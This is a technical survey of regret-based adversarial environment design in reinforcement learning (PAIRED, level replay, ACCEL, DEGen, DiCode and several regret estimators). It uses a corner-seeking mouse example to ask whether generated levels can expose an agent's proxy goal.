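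Disagreements that depend on several features at once are often rare in this way. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* gives the example of mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can walk around the door, so the door acts like any other piece of wall. The door blocks the way to the goal in only a very small fraction of layouts. An agent that has learned to ignore keys therefore does well in nearly every random maze.

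Designers can widen the level space by describing levels in a small programming language. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, presents MiniHack, a tool for doing this based on the dungeon game NetHack. One sample script draws two rivers, picks lava, water or ice for them at random, scatters monsters and turns 5% of the floor into trees. The level space varies only in what the script leaves to chance, so any feature the script holds constant could become a proxy.

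In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) regard the choice of free parameters as an important unsolved problem. They add that ordinary training has the same problem, since a fixed simulator also implicitly defines a space of possible environments.

### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues propose PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which trains three neural networks together. The generator builds levels. The learner, which they call the protagonist, is the agent the designer wants to train. The antagonist is another agent that plays the same levels, and PAIRED uses its return in place of the best achievable return, which is usually unknown.

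```
repeat:
    the generator builds a level θ
    the learner and the antagonist each play θ several times
    gap = antagonist's best return − learner's average return
    update the generator to increase the gap
    update the antagonist to increase the gap
    update the learner to reduce the gap
```

The two agents can also train on the ordinary reward, while only the generator trains on the gap. Dennis and colleagues found that this led to more complex behaviour, probably because the gap is a noisy signal.

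Suppose the learner is a corner-seeking mouse and the antagonist sometimes reaches the cheese wherever it is. The gap, like true regret, is then about zero in corner mazes and sealed mazes, and large in moved-cheese mazes. The generator therefore learns to produce more moved-cheese mazes, and the learner trains on them. The gap uses the antagonist's best attempt, so one success, even an accidental one, is enough to make it large.

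When quicker solutions earn more reward, the generator is rewarded most for the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the learner doesn't. It should therefore start with simple rooms where the cheese has been moved. The mouse is also most likely to find the cheese by chance in these rooms and learn from it.

This approach fails if both agents learn the same proxy, which is a real possibility because they train in the same way on the same levels. If both mice head for the corner, the gap is zero in every maze. The generator gains nothing by moving the cheese while the antagonist ignores it, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to seek cheese while the cheese stays in the corner. The three networks are then in a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing alone, and both agents keep the proxy.

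Dennis and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case. Their theorem assumes that the generator and the antagonist jointly play their best response to the learner, as if they were one player. The game then has two sides with exactly opposed interests, so the learner's policy has the smallest possible maximum regret. The two corner-seeking mice violate the assumption, because the generator and the antagonist could gain by changing together. Without this assumption, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the learner does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) also concludes that if the generator and the antagonist fail to coordinate, PAIRED minimises regret only relative to the antagonist's policy.

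Dennis and colleagues tested two variants of PAIRED with more varied antagonists. One used a population of agents, with the best performer in each level serving as the antagonist, and the other used two agents that could swap roles. Both did worse than ordinary PAIRED in their mazes, possibly because an antagonist that keeps changing can't coordinate with the generator.

The generator is also a reinforcement learner, and its task is hard. In the original experiments, it worked on a 15-by-15 grid with a border of walls, leaving 169 squares to fill. It placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks, one per step, and received its reward only after the two agents had played the finished maze. More than $10^{47}$ mazes were possible.

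The way a generator builds mazes greatly affected the results. Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that went through the 169 squares in order and decided what to put in each. Agents trained with it could solve only mazes with a path of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for the standard design. The researchers suspect that the untrained generator mostly produced impossible mazes, so the agents learned nothing, the gap stayed at zero and the generator had nothing to learn from.

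Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on hand-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose adversary minimised return and 0% for agents trained on random levels. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. These results measure how well an agent navigates an unfamiliar maze, not which goal it has learned. The goal's position varied throughout training, so there was no fixed location, such as the corner, for the agents to pursue instead.

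### Making PAIRED's generator easier to train

Later work found PAIRED difficult to run. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, trace this to several causes. The generator must make many decisions before it gets any reward, and the two agents whose performance determines that reward keep changing. The generator also often settles too early on a narrow range of designs. If it does so before it has tried moving the cheese, it may never reveal that the mouse is seeking the corner instead.

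The learner may also fail to improve after the generator finds a level where it falls short. In a car-racing task, the generator found tracks where the antagonist did much better than the learner, and the learner never caught up. The generator could then keep the gap large with simpler and simpler tracks. After five million steps, the learner still couldn't drive around plain circular tracks, although the antagonist, trained by the same algorithm on the same tracks, drove them easily.

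Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. One gave the generator and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping their choices varied. The other used behavioural cloning to train the learner to imitate the antagonist's actions as well as to earn reward. They trained on mazes with 25 wall blocks and tested on 12 unfamiliar mazes.

| Method | Average success rate on 12 test mazes |
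|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust level replay | 64% |

In car racing, the best version used both remedies and had each agent imitate the other. It beat robust level replay, so a trained generator can be competitive.

Cloning could help or hinder the search for proxies. An antagonist that seeks the cheese shows the mouse what to do when the cheese moves. But cloning also makes the two agents more alike, and PAIRED only detects a proxy that they don't share. Mediratta and colleagues measured success in new environments, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

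### Robust prioritized level replay

Prioritized level replay (PLR) fills its level buffer with randomly drawn levels, so it doesn't need a trained generator. Jiang and colleagues developed robust PLR, which instead scores levels by estimated regret and trains the learner only on levels from the buffer.

```
repeat:
    choose at random whether to explore or replay
    if exploring:
        draw a random level θ
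        the learner plays θ without training on it
    if replaying:
        pick a level θ from the buffer, favouring high scores
        the learner plays θ and trains on the result
    score θ by its estimated regret
    keep θ if its score is high enough for the buffer
```

Jiang and colleagues use a bound to justify leaving the random levels out of training, even though the learner plays them anyway. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $q$ of the training levels comes straight from the random generator, then at equilibrium the learner's largest regret is at most $2q$ above the smallest possible. When half of the training levels are random, the bound allows an excess of 1, so it guarantees nothing. When $q=0$, the excess disappears. In the mouse's case, the random levels would be nearly all corner mazes, and training on them would keep rewarding the proxy.

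Once a distinguishing level is in the buffer, replay can make it far more common in training. A standard rule gives each level a weight of one divided by its rank by score, so the top three levels have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. In a buffer of 100 levels, the top one gets about 19% of the replays chosen this way, even if the random generator produces such a level only once in 10,000 draws. The full rule also reserves some replays for levels the learner hasn't played for a long time, because their scores go out of date as the learner changes.

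The level has to turn up first, however. If a fraction $h$ of random draws are distinguishing levels, the expected number of draws before one appears is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{draws}]=\frac{1}{h}$$

For $h=0.0001$ that is 10,000 draws. There is a 37% chance of finding no distinguishing level in the first 10,000, and it takes about 30,000 draws to be 95% sure of finding at least one. A fast simulator can manage this, but at $h=10^{-12}$ the search is infeasible. Replay doesn't raise $h$, because each new draw is independent of earlier ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues refill their buffers from the original training distribution, so in their experiments $h$ equals $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in that distribution, and replay never finds one if $\alpha$ is zero.

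The level must also get a high score when it appears, or it will be discarded immediately. True regret would be high for a corner-seeking mouse in a maze where the cheese has been moved, but the estimated regret used as the score might not be.

Random search still worked surprisingly well. Well before 250 million training steps, both versions of PLR did better on test mazes than PAIRED, which had trained for three billion. The robust version also beat the original. Jiang and colleagues then trained car-racing agents on tracks made of smooth curves through at most 12 points and tested them on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. Robust PLR did better than the original PLR with half as many updates to the learner. Replacing robust PLR's random generator with PAIRED's produced better agents than PAIRED alone, but they were still worse on the Formula 1 circuits than agents trained on random tracks.

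Like the PAIRED results, these results measure capability. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the robust PLR agent had learned to solve mazes by roughly following the right-hand wall. This is a good way to explore a maze whatever the agent is looking for, so it reveals little about the agent's goal.

### ACCEL

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) adds to level replay a search for new levels similar to the useful ones replay finds. Its evolutionary algorithm, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), makes small random changes to those levels and keeps the results with high estimated regret.

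```
put some starting levels in the buffer
repeat:
    choose at random whether to explore or replay
    if exploring:
        draw and score a new level, without training on it
    if replaying:
        pick a level θ from the buffer and train the learner on it
        make a few small edits to θ to get a new level θ′
        the learner plays θ′ without training on it
        score θ and θ′
    keep the levels whose scores are high enough
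```

In the maze experiments, the starting levels were empty rooms, and an edit could add a block, remove one or move the goal. A single edit can therefore move the cheese out of the corner in any maze that has it there. If one edit in ten moves the cheese, roughly a tenth of the edited mazes will expose the corner-seeking mouse, even if only one in 10,000 randomly drawn mazes would. After the first success, further edits can produce many similar mazes.

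The edits also limit which levels ACCEL can produce. If they only alter walls, every descendant of a maze with cheese in the corner also has its cheese in the corner. ACCEL could then find mazes with the cheese elsewhere only among its starting levels and new random draws, much as level replay does.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also assume that regret changes smoothly under edits, so the neighbours of a high-regret level tend to have high regret too. This is plausible for difficulty, since one extra block usually makes a maze only slightly harder, but a proxy can make regret jump suddenly. In the five-by-five room, the mouse starts at bottom left and runs straight up to the top-left corner. Its regret is zero when the cheese is in that corner. Moving the cheese one square to the right raises the regret to about 0.656, because the best return is $0.9^4$ and the mouse gets nothing.

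ACCEL can find a sudden rise in regret that is one edit away, because a random edit can produce it. Disagreements that need several changes together are harder to find. Suppose a maze exposes a proxy only if it has both a locked door across the sole route and a key in a side passage. Adding only the key leaves the maze as easy as before, and adding only the door makes it unsolvable. Neither change raises regret by itself, so ACCEL has no basis for keeping the half-finished maze and must make both changes at once.

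Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training. Its agents solved 53% of them, compared with 25% for robust PLR, and all the other methods failed. In a task where a two-legged robot walks over rough ground, ACCEL's agents reached close to 75% of the best possible score, almost three times as much as robust PLR's. Adding edits to replay improved the results in both settings, though starting from simple levels mattered more for the walker.

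Although the maze experiment wasn't designed to test for proxies, it included three edited versions of the same maze that looked alike from the starting square but required the agent to go in a different direction in each. An agent that had learned to associate that view with one direction would fail in some of them. Edits can therefore break an accidental link between what the agent sees and what it should do, provided they change the correct action but not the view.

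Parker-Holder and colleagues expect larger level spaces to need something that promotes variety, because a search for high regret can keep returning to one weakness. CENIE, a later method that *TRACED* (2025) summarises, scores levels partly by how much they differ from the agent's past experience. MADRID, another later method, described by Samvelyan, searches for weaknesses in an already trained football-playing agent. For variety, it divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, mutates stored situations and keeps those with higher regret for each cell. It measures regret against several reference players, so it depends less on a single antagonist. One of the weaknesses it found involved the offside rule.

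### Building the level while the learner explores

Random draws and random edits both become less effective as levels grow, which has revived interest in trained generators. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduces DEGen, which makes the generator's task easier by building each level during play. The agent sees only a small area around itself, so the generator starts with a blank maze and fills in each part when it comes into view.

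This gives the generator more frequent feedback. Common estimates of regret are averages over the learner's steps. If $G_t$ is the amount that step $t$ contributes and the episode has $T$ steps, the estimate is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t G_t$. PAIRED's generator has to wait for the total. DEGen instead rewards each placement with the contributions from the steps between that placement and the next:

$$r_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=t_k}^{t_{k+1}-1}G_t$$

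where $t_k$ is the learner's step when the generator makes its $k$th placement. The generator also wastes no effort on parts of the maze that the agent never sees. And since different routes reveal different areas, the learner's own randomness makes the levels more varied.

In ordinary mazes, DEGen matched the replay methods by the end of training but learned more slowly at first. In mazes with a key and a locked door, it beat every other method on 13 by 13 grids, and the replay methods fell much further behind on 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 grids. All the test mazes with a locked door required the agent to unlock it, so this is evidence that a trained generator can find a rare but important kind of level that random sampling tends to miss.

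However, an agent that ignores keys has failed to learn a skill, which isn't quite the same as pursuing a different goal. DEGen might work less well on a mouse that always goes to the corner instead of to the cheese. To discourage impossible mazes, DEGen gives a score of zero to any level the learner has never solved. If the mouse never reached the cheese once it was moved, every maze with moved cheese would score zero, just as an impossible maze would.

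DEGen takes about four times as long to train as replay or ACCEL. It also requires a known correspondence between the level's parameters and what the agent sees, which is easy to specify in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or for a real robot.

### Levels written as code

Each method so far searches a space of levels that a person defined in advance by a set of parameters. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses a large language model to write new levels as Python programs. The method, DiCode, runs in Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights down through a series of floors. A program can set the starting map and equipment, change rules such as how much damage a weapon does, and define which achievements count as success.

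DiCode creates a level in four steps:

1. It picks an existing level that the agent solves at least half the time and that has no easier descendants, favouring those with high learnability.
2. The language model reads a description of that level, along with the agent's success rates, and describes a new one.
3. The model turns the description into code.
4. The agent plays the level briefly, and DiCode discards it if the program crashes.

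Agents trained with DiCode averaged a score of 48.55 on unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They defeated an enemy called the gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained by the other methods never defeated it.

Much of this gain seems to come from the larger space of possible levels. The competing methods could choose only among random seeds, which determine the terrain but not the rules, and none of them beat ordinary training with no adversary. DiCode's score fell to 42.82 when the language model could set a level's goal but not its starting conditions or rules. A version that could change everything but had no information about the agent's performance scored 41.12, so the larger space wasn't sufficient by itself.

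A language model could be good at suggesting distinguishing levels because it has some knowledge of which features of a task are incidental. If asked to vary a maze, it might well suggest moving the cheese. But DiCode looks for stepping stones, which are levels that the agent can nearly solve. A moved-cheese level that the mouse always failed would have no learnability, so DiCode would seldom replay it.

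When a language model writes levels as code, it also defines part of the reward. Each new level has its own goal, and DiCode gives the agent a bonus for achieving it that is at least twice the agent's recent average score in the real game. Without such a bonus, agents collected easy rewards and ignored the level's intended task. But if the model wrote a goal badly, the bonus would give the agent a strong incentive to do the wrong thing. The programs also run inside a fixed game engine, so they can't produce a disagreement between the proxy and the intended outcome that depends on something the engine can't represent.

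### Diffusion models and learned world models

Other recent generators learn from examples what levels look like. ADD, which Chung and colleagues published in 2024, does this with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a realistic example remains. *TRACED* describes ADD as first training the model on random levels, then using an estimate of the learner's regret at each step to steer new levels towards ones where the learner should do badly.

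This spares the designer from training a generator by trial and error. But the estimate comes from a network that has learned to predict the agent's returns. If that network was trained only on mazes with the cheese in the corner, it may have no basis for predicting that the mouse will fail when the cheese moves, and the direction of the nudge could be arbitrary.

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) replace the simulator with a world model, a network trained on recordings of past play to predict what the agent will see next. The agent practises entirely inside the model's predictions. Each level consists of a starting situation from the recordings and a number of steps to run, and prioritized replay selects the levels to practise again. On seven games from Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun, these agents did better on unseen levels than agents trained by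 existing methods.

This approach could bring adversarial training to tasks where nobody can build a simulator, but the recordings limit the level space. If the coin is at the right-hand end in every recording, no starting situation has it anywhere else, and replay can't add one. The reward is also unreliable outside the situations the recordings cover, because Güzel and colleagues use another network to predict it from the same recordings. In CoinRun, a network trained on such recordings could learn to predict a reward for reaching the end wall instead of the coin. The adversary would then compute regret from the proxy and fail to detect that it differs from the intended goal.

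## Estimating regret when the best possible score is unknown

Regret is the best achievable return on a level minus the learner's own return. The designer can measure the learner's return by letting it play the level a few times. The best achievable return is harder to find because it requires an optimal policy for that level, and a designer who already had optimal policies would have little reason to train a learner. Jiang and colleagues point out that the best return also varies between levels, so the designer can't substitute a constant for it.

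Practical methods therefore substitute something they can measure. If the substitute is $B(\theta)$, then

$$\hat G(\pi;\theta)=B(\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)=G^R(\pi;\theta)-\left[\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-B(\theta)\right]$$

so the estimate is too low by exactly the amount that the substitute falls short of the best return. This would do little harm if the shortfall were the same in every level, because the ranking of levels would survive. But many substitutes come from agents that may share the learner's proxy, and these fall furthest short in the distinguishing levels.

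The last column of this table gives each regret estimate for a corner-seeking mouse in a solvable maze where the cheese has been moved and the mouse has never reached it. With a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and no discounting, the mouse's true regret in that maze is 1.

| Estimator | Substitute for the best return | Main extra cost | Estimate (true regret is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Computed from the level | One solver run per level | 1 |
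| Fresh policy | Return of a policy trained on this level alone | One training run per level | 1 if that policy finds the cheese, otherwise 0 |
| Antagonist gap | Antagonist's return | A second agent | 0 if the antagonist also fails |
| Max-latest | Highest return seen in the level | One stored number per level | 0 |
| MaxMC | Highest return seen in the level | One stored number per level | 0 or below |
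| Positive value loss | Returns that beat the critic's prediction | Almost none | 0 if the critic expected a reward |

### Solving the level, or training a policy for it

Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate regret in their grid-worlds by using a graph algorithm to find the exact best return, then subtracting the learner's recent average return. They call this the oracle-latest estimator. In a simple maze, the algorithm only has to find the shortest path to the cheese, because the length of that path determines the best return.

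The search takes little compute in a maze of 169 squares, but it grows quickly when it must also track what happened earlier. If the maze also holds 13 objects, each of which the mouse can collect once, there are $169\times2^{13}$, or about 1.4 million, combinations of position and collected objects. Continuous movement and several interacting agents make the search even harder. Rutherford and colleagues used a score close to true regret for a single robot but left it out when four robots moved at once, because they couldn't easily measure it.

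An exact solver can also overstate regret, because it uses the whole maze, while a mouse that sees only nearby squares has to spend time looking for the cheese. As in the T-mazes described earlier, even the best policy for the mouse can't fully close the gap between them.

Where no solver exists, the designer can train a new policy on that level alone and use its return in place of the best possible score. The new policy has never seen a corner maze, so it cannot have learned the corner proxy. If the only reward in its level is for reaching cheese at bottom right, it either learns to go there or learns nothing useful. It also starts by moving more or less at random, so it is more likely to find the cheese than a mouse that always heads for the corner. In a large maze it may still never find the cheese, and the estimate is then zero.

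Training a fresh policy to score each level takes a lot of compute. Each agent in the maze experiments in *PACE* trained for about 245 million steps. If a fresh policy needed 100,000 steps per level, that many steps would be enough to score only about 2,450 levels, with none left to train the learner.

### Comparing the learner with an antagonist

PAIRED spreads this cost by training one antagonist on all the levels. If both agents' returns are averages, the best return cancels out of the comparison:

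$$V^R(\pi_B;\theta)-V^R(\pi_A;\theta)=G^R(\pi_A;\theta)-G^R(\pi_B;\theta)$$

where $\pi_A$ is the learner and $\pi_B$ the antagonist. The gap is the learner's regret minus the antagonist's regret. An antagonist that always finds the cheese has zero regret, and the gap is exact. If both mice have learned to go to the corner, each has a regret of 1 and the gap is $1-1=0$, unless the antagonist's best attempt, which PAIRED uses instead of the average, happens to succeed.

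Training a second agent takes less compute than training a fresh policy for each level, but it still adds substantial training time. In the maze experiments of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, PAIRED took about 23.5 hours on one GPU, compared with under 14 hours for a similar trained generator without an antagonist and about 7 hours for level replay.

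The same experiments come closest to measuring a blind spot that both agents share. In mazes with a key and a locked door, PAIRED's agents performed extremely poorly on test mazes where they had to unlock the door. The proposed explanation is that the antagonist had trained on the same levels as the learner, so it couldn't use the key either, and the generator had no incentive to build mazes that required it. This fits the equation above, but the experiment compared test scores and didn't measure the antagonist's regret. It also tested a missing skill rather than a wrong goal. Direct evidence about a shared proxy would require an antagonist that can reach the cheese but goes to the corner instead.

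### Using the learner's own record

The max-latest estimator of Abdel Sadek and colleagues needs no second agent. It subtracts the learner's current average return from the highest return anyone has recorded in that level during training:

$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}(\pi;\theta)=\hat V_{\max}(\theta)-\hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

If the mouse has never reached the cheese, the estimate is $0-0=0$, the same as for a sealed maze. If it succeeds once in 20 episodes, the highest return becomes 1 and the average becomes 0.05, so the estimate rises to 0.95. That is also the true regret of a mouse that succeeds 5% of the time.

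Whether the estimate works therefore depends on an accident. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent attempts, and these are the only attempts so far. The estimate stays at zero with probability at least $(1-p)^n$, and its average value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat G_{\text{max-latest}}\right]=1-(1-p)^n-p$$

The first two terms give the chance of at least one success, which is the average of the highest return. The last term is the mouse's average return. For 20 attempts:

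| Chance of reaching the cheese | True regret | Chance of no success in 20 attempts | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 36% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 82% | 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 98% | 0.02 |

True regret rises down the table while the average estimate falls, so the more consistently the mouse goes to the corner, the less likely the adversary is to detect the regret. A level that scores zero may also drop out of the buffer before the mouse has attempted it many times. Early training offers some protection, because a mouse that still moves at random may reach the cheese, and that success stays on record as long as the level is in the buffer.

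Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to measuring this effect in a test that distinguishes goals from capability. They trained some agents with max-latest and others with the exact solver. In their most complex task, ACCEL with max-latest did worse than random training. They attribute this to agents being unlikely to get high returns by chance in the distinguishing levels. Because they compared trained agents, the result supports their explanation but doesn't show how wrong the estimate was in each level.

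MaxMC, short for maximum Monte Carlo, is an earlier estimator from Jiang and colleagues. It also uses the highest recorded return, $R_{\max}$, but replaces the learner's measured return with the critic's prediction $\hat V(s_t)$ in each state $s_t$ that the learner passes through:

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(R_{\max}-\hat V(s_t)\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode. When rewards arrive throughout the episode, they use only the prediction at the start. The critic saves the learner from having to play many times, but it can add a second error. Suppose the critic has learned from corner mazes to predict a return of 1 until the mouse reaches the corner. In a moved-cheese maze that the mouse has never solved, each step on the way to the corner contributes $0-1=-1$, so the distinguishing level can score below a sealed maze where the critic correctly predicts nothing. After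 an accidental success, those steps contribute $1-1=0$, although the mouse still nearly always fails.

Positive value loss relies on the critic even more. It starts from the one-step prediction error

$$\delta_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

which is positive when a step turns out better than the critic expected. The score adds up the later errors from each step, with a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of distant ones, and counts only positive totals:

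$$\text{PVL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\max\left(\sum_{k\geq t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\right)$$

The learner's ordinary training already computes these errors, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Jiang and colleagues call it highly biased because it depends on the current policy, which may be poor. The error also has the wrong sign for a mouse that seeks the corner. When the mouse reaches an empty corner, the predicted return drops from 1 to 0 and the error is −1. The formula replaces the negative total with zero, which discards the evidence of failure. The original level replay used the absolute size of the error, which would have included this failure in the score. But absolute error doesn't generally correspond to regret, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it can favour policies with highly variable results.

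### What the common estimators select in practice

Rutherford and colleagues tested these scores on a task where a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Using their best agent trained by level replay with MaxMC, they gathered 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across ten bands of the agent's success rate from 0 to 1. The agent played each level again for 512 steps in ten parallel copies, and they compared the average scores with its success rate.

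On solvable levels, regret is roughly $1-p$ for success rate $p$, so a good estimate should fall as success rises. MaxMC and positive value loss rose instead, with correlations with success rate of 0.61 and 0.51. The absolute-error score was almost uncorrelated with success rate, at 0.07. MaxMC was also uncorrelated with learnability, the $p(1-p)$ score described earlier. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered too.

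The buffers showed the same pattern. Averaged over training, agents solved the levels in their level-replay and ACCEL buffers 84% to 97% of the time, and the average learnability was only 0.01 or 0.02 out of a possible 0.25. For comparison, the random levels drawn for the learnability method had an average success rate of 69%, though with a different agent playing. The levels that method selected had an average learnability of 0.22.

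Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause. The robot sees its surroundings only through simulated laser readings, which makes it hard to predict how an episode will end. Their test measured capability, since the robot's observations include the direction of its goal. But an adversary with the same bias would favor mazes the mouse already solves, which are the ones with cheese in the corner, so it would be poor at revealing that the mouse seeks the corner rather than the cheese.

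### Maximised Negative Advantage

A newer estimator, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), uses the outcomes that positive value loss discards, which are those worse than the critic predicted. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* derives MNA from the observation that a learner sometimes reaches a promising position and then wastes it. In a deterministic level, another policy could copy the learner's moves up to that position and continue from there, so if the critic is accurate, the best possible return is at least as high as the return predicted at the most promising position.

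Let $Q_m$ be the discounted reward collected in the $m$ steps after step $t$, plus the discounted prediction for the position reached:

$$Q_m=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k}+\gamma^m\hat V(s_{t+m})$$

The estimate of regret over $n$ steps compares the highest of these values with the last:

$$\hat G_t^{(n)}=\max_{0\leq m\leq n}Q_m-Q_n$$

Suppose the predicted return is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.8 when the mouse enters the right corridor, and falls to 0.1 when it turns back. Without discounting, the estimate over the whole stretch is $0.8-0.1=0.7$. MNA averages the estimates for different values of $n$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^n$, and then averages over the episode. Estimates over longer stretches depend less on the critic's prediction of the learner's performance but are noisier, and the weights balance these two effects.

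For the corner-seeker, the predicted return falls from 1 to 0 at the empty corner, so this part of the score is high even if the mouse has never found the cheese. However, an overconfident critic would also give high scores to sealed mazes. MNA therefore sets the result to zero for any level the learner has never solved, so, like max-latest, it misses regret on those levels. Once the mouse has reached the cheese by accident, its failures can give the level a high score.

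The researchers tested MNA in plain mazes, mazes with a key and a locked door, and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes into place. They ran each method eight times and tested the agents on hand-designed levels, eight for each kind of maze and 20 for Sokoban. The table gives average success rates.

| Training method and score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
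| Level replay, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Level replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Level replay, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

A bad regret estimate can make training with an adversary worse than training without one. This happened in the key mazes when level replay used the older scores, whereas MNA raised its success rate to 84%. The trained generator DEGen also did no better than random levels when it maximised either of the older scores.

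Sokoban is an exception, because ACCEL did much better there with MaxMC than with MNA. This may be because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are already hard, which could make a score that favours the hardest solvable levels less useful than one that favours manageable ones. All three tasks measured capability.

### Scoring a level by how much the learner changes

*PACE* (Parameter Change Environment Design) avoids estimating the best return, because it scores a level by how far a trial update moves the learner's parameters. If $w$ is the list of parameters, $\alpha$ the step size and $J$ the learner's objective in the level, the argument has three steps:

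1. For a small change $\Delta w$, the improvement is approximately $\nabla J\cdot\Delta w$, where $\nabla J$ is the direction in which the objective rises fastest.
2. A plain gradient update moves the parameters by $\Delta w=\alpha\nabla J$, so $\nabla J=\Delta w/\alpha$.
3. Substituting this into the first step gives an improvement of approximately $\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2/\alpha$, which is the score.

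PACE measures the change in one pass over the parameters, with no further play. An earlier method compares the learner's returns before and after an update, so it has to replay the level, typically for 1,000 to 10,000 extra steps. PACE still has to compute a trial update for every level it scores.

The derivation assumes one small step along the true gradient, which *PACE* acknowledges is an idealisation. In the experiments, each update made several passes over the same data and capped the size of the gradient. Noise inflates the score, because the expected squared length of a noisy gradient is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise. A level can therefore score highly because its results are erratic.

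PACE outperformed the other methods on both benchmarks. In the maze benchmark, ten agents per method trained on 15-by-15 mazes and then attempted 12 hand-designed mazes. Agents trained with PACE solved 83% on average, compared with 70% for ordinary level replay, 65% for both robust level replay and ACCEL, and 60% for random training. They also solved 72.3% of 51-by-51 mazes. In Craftax, after a billion training steps, PACE agents averaged a reward of 31.2 on 20 worlds, compared with 27.7 for random training and 25.4 for the best replay method.

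These margins probably overstate PACE's advantage, because the researchers chose its settings using the same 12 mazes and 20 worlds on which they report the results. On Craftax, PACE's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) is 0.694 in the main text but 0.750 in the appendix.

Neither benchmark measured which goal the agents had learned. The formula suggests that PACE could sometimes detect a proxy before the first success. If the critic predicts a reward in the corner and none arrives, the prediction error changes the policy, so the level gets a positive score. But a sealed maze could produce the same error. The score also measures the size of an update but not its direction, so a corner maze that makes the mouse better at seeking the corner can score as highly as a moved-cheese maze that corrects it.

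### Estimating whether a level is solvable

In a task where success earns 1 and failure 0, a designer who knows that a level is solvable knows that its best return is 1. The method of So and colleagues, described earlier, trains a classifier to predict which conditions are survivable. The training data combine conditions already proved safe, with weight $\alpha$, and results from the current policy, with weight $1-\alpha$.

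For a condition that some policy has survived, the ideal output is

$$\frac{\alpha d+(1-\alpha)\rho\,p}{\alpha d+(1-\alpha)\rho}$$

where $p$ is the current policy's chance of staying safe, $\rho$ is how often the condition appears among the current policy's samples, and $d$ is how often it appears among the proven ones. If $p=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and the two frequencies are equal, the output is 0.92. The condition therefore still counts as survivable, although the current policy usually fails there. For an impossible condition, the ideal output is zero.

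This would help an adversary keep a moved-cheese maze that the mouse solved once and now fails. It doesn't help with a maze outside the proven set, where $d$ is zero and the ideal classifier returns the current policy's chance of success. If that policy always heads for the corner, its chance is zero in every moved-cheese maze. A real classifier might generalise from mazes the mouse has solved, but if all of those have cheese in the corner, it could learn to treat only corner mazes as solvable.

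So and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reserving some training for conditions that no policy has yet survived. An adversary for mazes could likewise keep trying some levels with a score of zero. So and colleagues' experiments use only a safety objective, so they show that the method expands what an agent can do safely but don't test whether it corrects a proxy.

### Choosing an estimator and checking it

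An exact solver is the best choice when a level has known rules and a modest number of states, as in grid mazes and small puzzles. Designers can run it once when the level enters the buffer and store the answer, because the best return doesn't change as the learner improves. If finding the best return takes too much compute, a faster program that checks only whether the goal is reachable can still distinguish impossible mazes from solvable ones the learner hasn't solved.

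When no solver is available, a separately trained policy is most useful as an audit. A designer could score every level with an estimator that needs little compute, draw a random sample of those that score zero, and train a fresh policy on each. If a tenth of the zero-scoring levels are solvable, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one, but the audit reveals a solvable level only if the fresh policy succeeds on it. When this takes too much compute, several reference agents with different training histories, like the reference players in Samvelyan's football experiments, are safer than one antagonist trained alongside the learner.

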